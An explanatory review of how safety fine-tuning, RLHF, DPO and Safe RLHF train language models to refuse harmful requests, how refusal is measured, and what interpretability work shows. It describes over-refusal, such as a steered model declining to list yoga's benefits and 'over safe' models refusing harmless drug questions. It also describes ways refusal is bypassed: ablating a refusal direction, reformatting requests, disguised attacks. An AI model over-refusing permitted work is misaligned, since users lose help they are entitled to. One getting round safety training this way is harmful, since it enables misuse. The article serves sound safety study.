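# Safety fine-tuning and preference optimisation as fixes for harmful answers: what they achieve and what they leave unexplained

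## How models are trained to refuse, and how the result is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen data, then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of fine-tuning that aims to make the assistant decline harmful queries, meaning requests that its developer does not want it to fulfil. Preference optimisation is a family of methods that train a model on comparisons between answers, and developers use it for safety as well as for helpfulness and tone.

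Both kinds of training change what a model writes, often by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether this training also repairs whatever made the model give a harmful answer.

### Why a model answers harmful queries at all

Pretraining does not reward refusal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A forum page that opens with a question, dangerous or not, usually continues with an answer, so a pretrained model is likely to produce one.

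Teaching the model to follow instructions makes the problem worse, so refusal has to be trained separately. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, describe an instruction-tuned model as one that attempts any task a user can put into words, provided that it has the relevant capability. InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that Ouyang's team built at OpenAI, fits this description. The team prioritised helpfulness during training, and they wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could lead to harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

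### Supervised safety fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is imitation. The developer collects harmful queries, has people or another model write a good refusal to each, and trains the model to reproduce those refusals. For a query $x$ and a model refusal $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the refusal a higher probability. Developers mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers, since a model that sees only refusals will learn to refuse everything.

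The loss used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards good answers but has no term that directly penalises bad ones, as Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) point out in *ORPO*. They trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred answers from a public set of human comparisons. During training, the probability of the rejected answers rose too, and sometimes ended up above that of the preferred answers. The likely reason is that both kinds of answer are dialogue in a similar register, so training on one partly trains the model to produce the other.

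### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF brings in the comparison that imitation lacks. It usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT. The developer samples several answers to each prompt and asks people which they prefer, then fits a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A reward gap of 1 means that about 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training picks the $\phi$ that makes the recorded choices most probable:

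$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

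$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from answers like those the starting model writes, and its scores are unreliable on other kinds of text. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer, which in safety training would most likely be a stock apology.

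As a side effect, this penalty keeps the new model close to one that would have answered the harmful query.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward $r$, the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\right).$$

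The best model is the starting model with high-reward answers scaled up and low-reward answers scaled down. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It's a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

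Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the language model itself. Write $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

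The KL penalty has not gone away. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it is implicit in the comparison with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

An invented example with $\beta = 0.1$ makes the formula concrete. The prompt is a harmful query, the chosen answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer complies. The log-probabilities of the two answers are:

| | Starting model | After some training | Change |
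|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen refusal | −22 | −20 | +2 |
| Rejected answer | −23 | −25 | −2 |

The difference between the two changes is $2 - (-2) = 4$, which $\beta$ scales to a margin of 0.4. Since $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.599$, the loss is $-\log 0.599 \approx 0.513$. Before training, both changes and the margin were zero, so the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The refusal was about 2.7 times as likely as the compliant answer before training and is about 148 times as likely after it. The gradient weakens as the margin grows because it is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.40.

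The DPO loss can fall even as the refusal becomes less likely, because it depends on the gap between the refusal and the compliant answer. If the refusal had fallen to −24 and the compliant answer to −29, the difference would still be 4 and the loss still 0.513, although the refusal would now be less likely than at the start. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a case in which training on refusals widened the gap but lowered the refusal rate.

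Hong and colleagues proposed odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a weighted penalty to the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The penalty shrinks as the odds of that answer, $P/(1-P)$, grow relative to the odds of the rejected one. ORPO needs neither a reward model nor a frozen reference copy, so a developer can run it in a single stage.

### What the measures count

The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a test set that the model declines. The easiest way to measure it is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, but warned that it detects memorised refusals without checking whether the text is coherent or harmful. The method therefore counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and useless rambling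 as compliance.

So they added a second score, for which a classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of answers to harmful queries that such a judge labels as giving harmful help. The unsafe rate and the refusal rate don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still give no harmful help. The attack success rate is the unsafe rate on a set of harmful queries, which are often disguised to get past refusal. A model can have a very low unsafe rate on plain requests and a high attack success rate on disguised ones.

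A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on all of these measures, so over-refusal needs its own test. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill the lights in a room.

A model's measured refusal rate can differ greatly between studies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an open chat model that Meta released in 2024. Zhao and colleagues used phrase matching to detect refusals and found that it refused 96.0% of the requests in AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions. Razin and colleagues report a refusal rate of 74.4% for the same model, before any training of their own, on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. When Zhao's group changed only the formatting around each request, the AdvBench figure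 fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Judges add noise to the measurements. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time when they compared answers. Ouyang's team also stopped asking them whether an output was "potentially harmful", because the labellers had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. The team asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content. Automatic judges are consistent, but they can repeat the same errors. Zhao and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on harmful requests that three chat models had accepted, and it flagged between 37.3% and 59.4% of them, depending on the model. In that test it classified requests rather than answers, but the miss rate is still a reason for caution about any unsafe rate based on a single classifier.

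If a model's rate of harmful answers falls from 10% to 5% after training, measured on the same prompts with the same judge, that is decent evidence that the training had an effect. But a rate of 5% in one paper and 10% in another is close to no evidence about which model is safer, because the papers may have used different prompts or judges.

### Where a failure can sit inside the model

An unsafe rate records that harmful help came out. It carries no information about how. At least three separate things have to be in place or absent for a given result:

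- **Recognising harm.** The model's internal state on a harmful query has to differ from its state on a harmless one.
- **Turning recognition into refusal.** That difference has to affect the output.
- **Being able to produce the harmful content.** A model without the relevant knowledge gives no harmful help even if it never refuses.

More varied training examples should help if a model fails to detect the harm in some kind of request, but they may not address the problem if it detects the harm and answers anyway.

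Telling these apart requires looking at activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from those numbers. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained probes on roughly 560,000 labelled web comments to separate toxic from harmless text, reaching over 91% accuracy on each of four models. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, so they also subtracted the probe's direction from the activations while the model wrote. This lowered the toxicity score of Llama-3.1-8B's output from 0.496 to 0.335, which is much better evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

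Ablation is the cruder test, in which researchers switch off part of a model and see what stops working. Its best-known use in this field is on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues calculated as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed this component, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to answer them. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. The result held across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, though later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) and studies that *Minionese* (2026) reviews, disputes that a single direction is the whole mechanism.

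The models produced harmful content as soon as the ablation removed refusal, with no new training, so they were already able to produce it.

The refusal direction might represent harm or only refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. The informative cases were the models' mistakes, where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the activations for these mistakes grouped, on average, by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped instead by whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

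They supported this by intervening on the model's activations. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, so the right reply was "No". Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things.

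The method also sorts attacks by the step they defeat. The model internally represented some persuasively reworded requests as harmless, so it failed to recognise the harm. Other disguises lowered the refusal signal, in some cases while the harm signal stayed high. A judge would give the answers from both kinds of attack the same label.

Models register harm and answer anyway less consistently than the paper's headline suggests. Zhao's group turned the harm signal into a classifier and ran it on harmful requests that each model had accepted. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama-2-Chat, but 59.3% in Llama-3-Instruct and 54.6% in Qwen2-Instruct. For the last two models, a good part of the failures could have occurred because the model didn't detect the harm, or the signal could be too imprecise to tell.

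### The symptom critique

Many researchers who study these internals think that safety training treats symptoms. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, call for solutions that address "root causes rather than symptoms". Yang and colleagues grant that the training reduces harmful output, and object that poor knowledge of how it does so limits anyone's ability to explain why attacks still work. Put so that evidence can count against it, the critique makes three claims:

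1. The harmful capability remains in the model after training.
2. The training signal does not identify which internal step failed.
3. Failures on new kinds of input therefore cannot be predicted.

Researchers can test whether capability remains by disabling refusal and checking how good the model's harmful answers are. Arditi's ablations support the critics' view that it does remain, at least in the open chat models of 2023 and 2024, and the KL penalty is a reason to expect the same in other models.

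The training signal does not identify which step in the model failed, because every loss above depends only on the query and on the probability or score of an answer's text. If one model misses the harm in a request, another recognises it but complies, and both write the same answer, they get the same "rejected" label. Training may well repair the faulty step anyway, since it adjusts weights throughout the network, but whether it does is an open question. Zhao's group found a hint that it tends not to. When they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of *accepting* harmful requests, the models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harm signal barely changed, as if the training had affected only the link from recognition to refusal. That experiment was small and narrow, and it trained models in the opposite direction from safety training, so it is weak evidence about what safety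 training does.

The claim about prediction matters most in practice, but its "therefore" is the weakest step in the argument, because people forecast plenty of things without knowing the mechanism. Some evidence also suggests that training carries over to inputs it didn't cover. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was English, and the model still followed instructions in other languages, though it often answered in English. On the critics' side, Jain and colleagues point out that safety datasets are usually much smaller and less varied than pretraining data, so a model can be competent in a language or format in which it was never trained to refuse. In their experiments on artificial data, disguised unsafe inputs produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and the change made by safety training did not take effect. A developer who knew that could say in advance which inputs to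 worry about, which an unsafe rate alone would not show.

### The engineering reply

Measured results can justify trusting a remedy before anyone knows how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed how it acts in 1971, and they were right to, because patients got better. Understanding the mechanism doesn't replace that evidence, since drugs with a convincing mechanism often fail in trials. A developer who understood refusal perfectly would still have to test the model, and one who has tested it well already has much of what they need to decide whether to release it.

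Ouyang and colleagues argue that working on real systems gives a clear empirical feedback loop about what works and what doesn't, which they think is essential for improving the techniques. Their final training run for the largest InstructGPT used under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. To check that the results carried over, they tested on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They also found that reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted other labellers' choices almost as accurately as those of the original group (69.6% against 72.4%). Explanations of how refusal works inside models have been less stable. Researchers proposed a single refusal direction in 2024, and by 2025 others were arguing for many, so a developer who had waited for agreement on the mechanism would still not have trained a model this way.

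The obvious objection to the comparison with drug trials is that a trial samples from the patients who will take the drug, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that nobody tested. Engineers can partly address this by including attackers in the trial. Ouyang's team suggested having labellers search for a model's worst behaviour and adding what they find to the training data, and a developer can repeat that with every version. How much this helps depends on whether success against known attacks carries over to unknown ones. A developer can measure that by training on some families of attack, holding one family back, and comparing the scores. If the model resists the held-back family about as well as the rest, the engineers have the prediction that the critics call impossible. A much higher attack success rate on the held-back family would show that a low unsafe rate on familiar tests is a poor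 guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

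## Safe RLHF: three rounds of human feedback on one small model

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University used RLHF specifically to reduce harmful answers, and released the training code and the data from every round. They started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers, sometimes to the same prompt, which annotators could then compare. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the model's answers on the test set harmful before training, and 2.45% after three rounds.

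### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If someone asks how to commit a crime, a clear and complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. If annotators can give only a single preference label, their choice depends on how each of them weighs helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues therefore asked for the two judgments separately. Annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

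The scheme comes from a sibling project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset built largely from Alpaca-7B's answers to provocative questions. It holds 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. Annotators judged each pair as a whole, so a pair with a harmful question counts as safe if the answer steers the user away from harm. They agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, but on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

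Asking annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately seems to have helped a little. In the Safe RLHF project, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with the separate labels.

### The cost model and the constraint

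The team fitted an ordinary reward model $R$ to the helpfulness rankings. For harm they trained a second network, the cost model $C$, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that should be positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Let $y_1$ be the more harmful of two answers and $y_2$ the less harmful, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and $-1$ for one they labelled safe. The loss is

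$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which only ranks the answers. The other terms set the zero point of the cost scale. For an answer that annotators labelled harmful, the label term is about 0.13 if the model gives it a cost of 2 and about 2.13 if the model gives it a cost of −2, so training pushes a negative cost up past zero.

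With a meaningful zero, the developer can ask for the most helpful model whose answers stay on the safe side of it. Dai and colleagues wanted $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer, but reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The number $d$ sets a safety margin. It was 0 in the first round and 3 in the later two, where the average cost therefore had to be −3 or lower. The usual KL penalty still applied.

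To train under a constraint, the team used a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ on the cost that changes during training. The model's weights move to lower $-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda J_C$, and after each step the multiplier moves too:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C.$$

When the average cost is over the limit, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ grows, so harm counts for more in the next step. $\lambda$ shrinks when the model is within the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. In the third round the team used $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting $\lambda$ of 1, so an average cost one unit over the limit would raise $\lambda$ to about 1.04 in one step. The team also tried fixing the weight in advance, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than adjusting $\lambda$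 during training.

### What the three rounds achieved

The team ran the whole RLHF cycle three times, with new answers, labels, reward model and cost model each time. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest checkpoint and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Ouyang's team had suggested a similar approach for InstructGPT.

Before the first round, about half of Alpaca-7B's answers scored above zero on a cost model fitted to data from all three rounds. Costs fell clearly after the first round, and fewer answers scored above zero after the second. The third round mostly raised helpfulness while keeping most answers harmless, as one would expect from a multiplier that decreases once the constraint is met.

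Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the checkpoints' answers in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. These are the gains of the final model, Beaver-v3, over Alpaca-7B:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | +363.86 | +237.98 |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |

Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of 364 points means people would find Beaver-v3's answer more helpful about 89% of the time, and a lead of 238 means about 80%.

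The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% is good evidence that the training worked on requests of this kind, since the crowdworkers judged both models on the same evaluation set. It is less clear how far the improvement extends to other requests. The test set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so some of the test attacks came from the same researchers and targeted the same sort of weakness as the training attacks. The team didn't reserve a whole family of attacks for testing.

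"Safe RLHF" also does not report an over-refusal rate. Helpfulness scores on safety-related prompts are a poor substitute, because a polite and informative refusal can score well on them. The paper lists as one improvement that Beaver-v3 declined to argue for restricting access to education, although a debating class might reasonably ask for that argument.

### When safe answers pay for a harmful one

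Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5. The average is $(9 \times (-1) + 5)/10 = -0.4$, so the constraint with $d = 0$ holds, although one answer in ten is harmful. The multiplier then shrinks, and training gives more weight to helpfulness. The margin added by the stricter limit in later rounds makes this harder but still possible. Nine answers at −4 and one at +5 average −3.1, which satisfies that limit.

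Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation", and their measurements suggest that it happens in practice. When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the average cost was −6.92, well below zero, but the cost model still scored 23% of the answers as unsafe. In another experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

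To fix this, they replace each cost with $\max(C, 0)$ before averaging. The nine safe answers then each contribute 0 instead of −1, the harmful one still contributes 5, and the average is 0.5. The only way to bring the average to zero is to fix the harmful answer. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by cost, trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and applies the penalty only to the unsafe ones. The penalty weight never falls during training, though it has a ceiling.

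The table gives the share of answers that each judge considered safe.

| Starting model | Judge | Before | Safe RLHF | Rectified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 43.99% | 90.58% | 96.08% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 23.74% | 51.16% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cost model | 41.59% | 76.74% | 91.46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 21.98% | 45.91% | 68.60% |

The cost-model rows are weaker evidence, because the same cost model supplied the training signal for the rectified method. GPT-4, which had no part in the training, also rated the rectified method much safer, so the improvement is probably real. But GPT-4 judged about half of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, compared with the 2.45% that Dai's crowdworkers reported for Beaver-v3. The prompts and the judge differ, but the lower figure clearly doesn't hold on every test.

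Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, worried about a different weakness. Training only ever sees a sample of answers, so the true average cost may be over the limit even when the measured one is under it. They train against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost and then put the finished model through a test on prompts kept out of training. The test computes an upper bound on the true average,

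$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the measured average over $m$ answers, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the procedure returns no model at all.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. GPT-4 also compared its answers with Safe RLHF's on 100 prompts. For harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the method's answer in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. For helpfulness, it preferred the method's answer in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30.

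The guarantee still concerns only the average. The ten answers in the example have a standard deviation of about 1.9, and $U$ is about +0.43 at 90% confidence, so the model fails. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the estimate of the average is much more precise, $U$ falls to about −0.33, and the model passes even though 100 of the answers are harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken when people rephrase requests to evade detection.

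### What the cost model reacts to

All of these methods rely on the cost model to recognise harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model often penalises alarming words in harmless answers. In one example, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the answer says it can't realistically be done without a lockpick. The cost model scored this answer 0.80, which is unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to an answer that refused to help someone obtain confidential data and called the idea dangerous and unethical. A model trained on that score would lose reward for explaining its refusal.

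The size of the problem is uncertain. Pandit's group tested 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, and the cost model classified only 94 as safe, while human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. But when Peng's group ran a released Safe RLHF cost model on a different test set, it classified over 90% of the Safe RLHF model's answers as safe. Pandit's group used prompts rich in sensitive terms, which may explain much of the difference, and was promoting a rival method. The individual examples are convincing, so some sensitivity to keywords seems likely.

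Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that ranking several answers produces many more comparisons than safety labels, so the comparisons can cause a safe answer to be scored as unsafe merely because it is less safe than another. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes two label terms for every comparison, so the number of label terms grows at the same rate as the number of comparisons.

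Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels and changed the penalty. Human judges gave the resulting model a win rate against Safe RLHF of 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness over 1,172 prompts. The new penalty still applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so safe answers can compensate for harmful ones.

Adding more safety examples doesn't reliably teach a model to look past the wording either. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with increasing amounts of safety data. Its safety scores fluctuated, while its general ability tended to decline. They describe the result as "over safe", meaning that the model refuses more without understanding what makes an answer safe. They give the example of two similar names, acetaminophen (paracetamol)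 and acetomorphine (heroin). A model that doesn't know the difference can avoid helping with heroin only by refusing questions about both.

Tan's group split harmful prompts by whether the harm appears in the intent or the content. On prompts with malicious intent but no explicitly harmful content, safety improved quickly with more data and then levelled off. On prompts with harmful content but no malicious intent, safety kept improving. The group thinks the model lacked knowledge there, which alignment training is poorly suited to provide. With 14,000 safety examples chosen with this difference in mind, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a safety score of 0.902, compared with 0.775 for ordinary DPO with 60,000. The group also changed the training algorithm, so the gain can't be attributed to the choice of data alone.

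### Harm that the request doesn't mention

A request can also be dangerous without containing any alarming words. In *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on such requests. They wrote 455 innocent-sounding questions and paired each with an image that reveals a hazard, so a model has to predict what would happen if the user followed its advice. They also rewrote the questions to make malicious intent explicit. GPT-5 and another model judged the answers, counting an answer as a failure if it didn't identify the risk at all.

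DPO on BeaverTails-V, a set of comparisons between answers about images, cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's failure rate by 38.9 percentage points on the malicious versions of the questions but by only 14.1 points on the innocent ones. The model still failed on roughly 78% of the innocent questions, down from 92.3%.

DPO raised the failure rate of Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model, on the innocent questions from 67.5% to 78.7% when the training data was BeaverTails-V, and to 69.0% when it was another dataset, SPA-VL. (These figures follow the paper's results table; its text attributes the smaller rise to BeaverTails-V.) When Wen and colleagues instead gave the model without DPO written safety guidance for the relevant category of harm, its failure rate fell to 16.7%. So the model could foresee many of these consequences when prompted to consider them, but preference training had not made it do so unprompted. Of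 the tokens whose probabilities DPO changed most, 56.1% were punctuation, which suggests that the model had learned a format more than a way of judging risk.

Training aimed at the problem did much better, cutting failures to 5.7%. The team rewarded the model for writing what it would have written with the guidance when the guidance was absent, and combined this reward with a score for the final answer. Part of the training data came from the same pipeline as the test, so the model may do worse on unrelated hazards, but the result is evidence against any claim that training can't reduce this kind of failure.

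### What the labels leave open

Dai and colleagues attributed most of the types of attack that succeeded during red-teaming to the tendency of language models to follow instructions. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The method doesn't depend on it, because the labels record only which answers people prefer and which they consider harmful.

Alpaca-7B could already write both harmless and harmful answers to some prompts. Training may have made it better at recognising harm or more willing to refuse, or may only have taught it to avoid wording that the cost model scores badly. The drop to 2.45% is consistent with all three explanations, and it doesn't show why Alpaca-7B complied in the first place.

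## Claude and GPT models: refusal scores near the ceiling

Companies that sell access to chatbots do safety training on a much larger scale than the Safe RLHF project did, and their models now give harmful help on only a few percent of plain harmful queries. Most of the public evidence for this comes from system cards, documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety test results.

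### Anthropic's scores since Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tests each Claude model on single requests that clearly break the company's usage policy. It reports the harmless response rate, the share of requests where the answer did not facilitate the harm. Subtracting that from 100% gives the unsafe rate. Anthropic measures over-refusal on a separate set of requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer.

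According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the harmless response rate rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, so harmful answers fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. Over-refusal barely changed. An automated auditor also held 1,160 long simulated conversations with each model, and Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

The table adds later models from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The last column concerns classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor a conversation and can block an answer whatever the model would have written.

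| Model | Card | Harmless responses | Over-refusal | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | August 2025 | 97.27% | 0.05% | Not stated |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 98.76% | 0.08% | Not stated |
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 99.27% | 0.71% | Unclear |
| Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 98.53% | 0.41% | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 97.84% | 0.06% | Unclear |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 97.46% | 0.35% | Off |
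| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 97.09% | 0.03% | Off |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 96.94% | 0.01% | Off |
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 96.65% | 0.59% | Off |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.34% | 0.09% | Off |

(The April harmless rates are averages of the card's figures for seven languages. The July figures are for the API, which gives developers direct access to the model, with no system prompt.)

The test changed too much over the past year for Claude's slightly lower scores to show that it got worse. The 2025 test was in English only, and Anthropic had already added policy areas and replaced some prompts since the release of Opus 4. The 2026 tests cover seven languages, and by April Anthropic had also added a category for illegal and controlled substances, which turned out to be difficult. Scores are comparable within a card but mostly not across cards.

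Some differences within a card probably reflect how readily a model refuses, more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Opus 4.6, for example, was more cautious in Arabic than in English. It gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests in Arabic and 98.37% in English, but it also refused 1.09% of harmless requests in Arabic and 0.39% in English. Other differences look like improvements in judgment. Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures, which a change in caution alone would not produce.

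Anthropic also tested its models as they run on claude.ai, its consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) includes safety guidance. Opus 5's harmless response rate rose from 96.34% through the API to 98.54% on claude.ai, which means about 60% fewer harmful answers. Over-refusal rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. The claude.ai runs also always used extended reasoning, while the API runs used it only some of the time. But in the 2025 tests, extended reasoning changed the harmless rate by less than one percentage point, so the system prompt probably accounts for most of the improvement.

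That improvement came without retraining the model. Opus 5 could already answer many of these requests safely but didn't do so on the API. Wen and colleagues similarly found that written guidance reduced a small model's failures on hidden hazards.

### The dip in one category

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, scored 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the gap almost entirely to conversations about illegal and controlled substances, in which Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6.

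The change on illegal substances could plausibly account for the lower overall score. The July test covers 16 policy areas. If the April test had about as many and weighted them equally, a 22-point rise in one area's failure rate would lower the overall score by $22/16 \approx 1.4$ points, even if no other area changed. Mythos Preview also scored within a fraction of a point of the two older models on the harder set of single requests, which contained no prompts about illegal substances, and this supports the same explanation.

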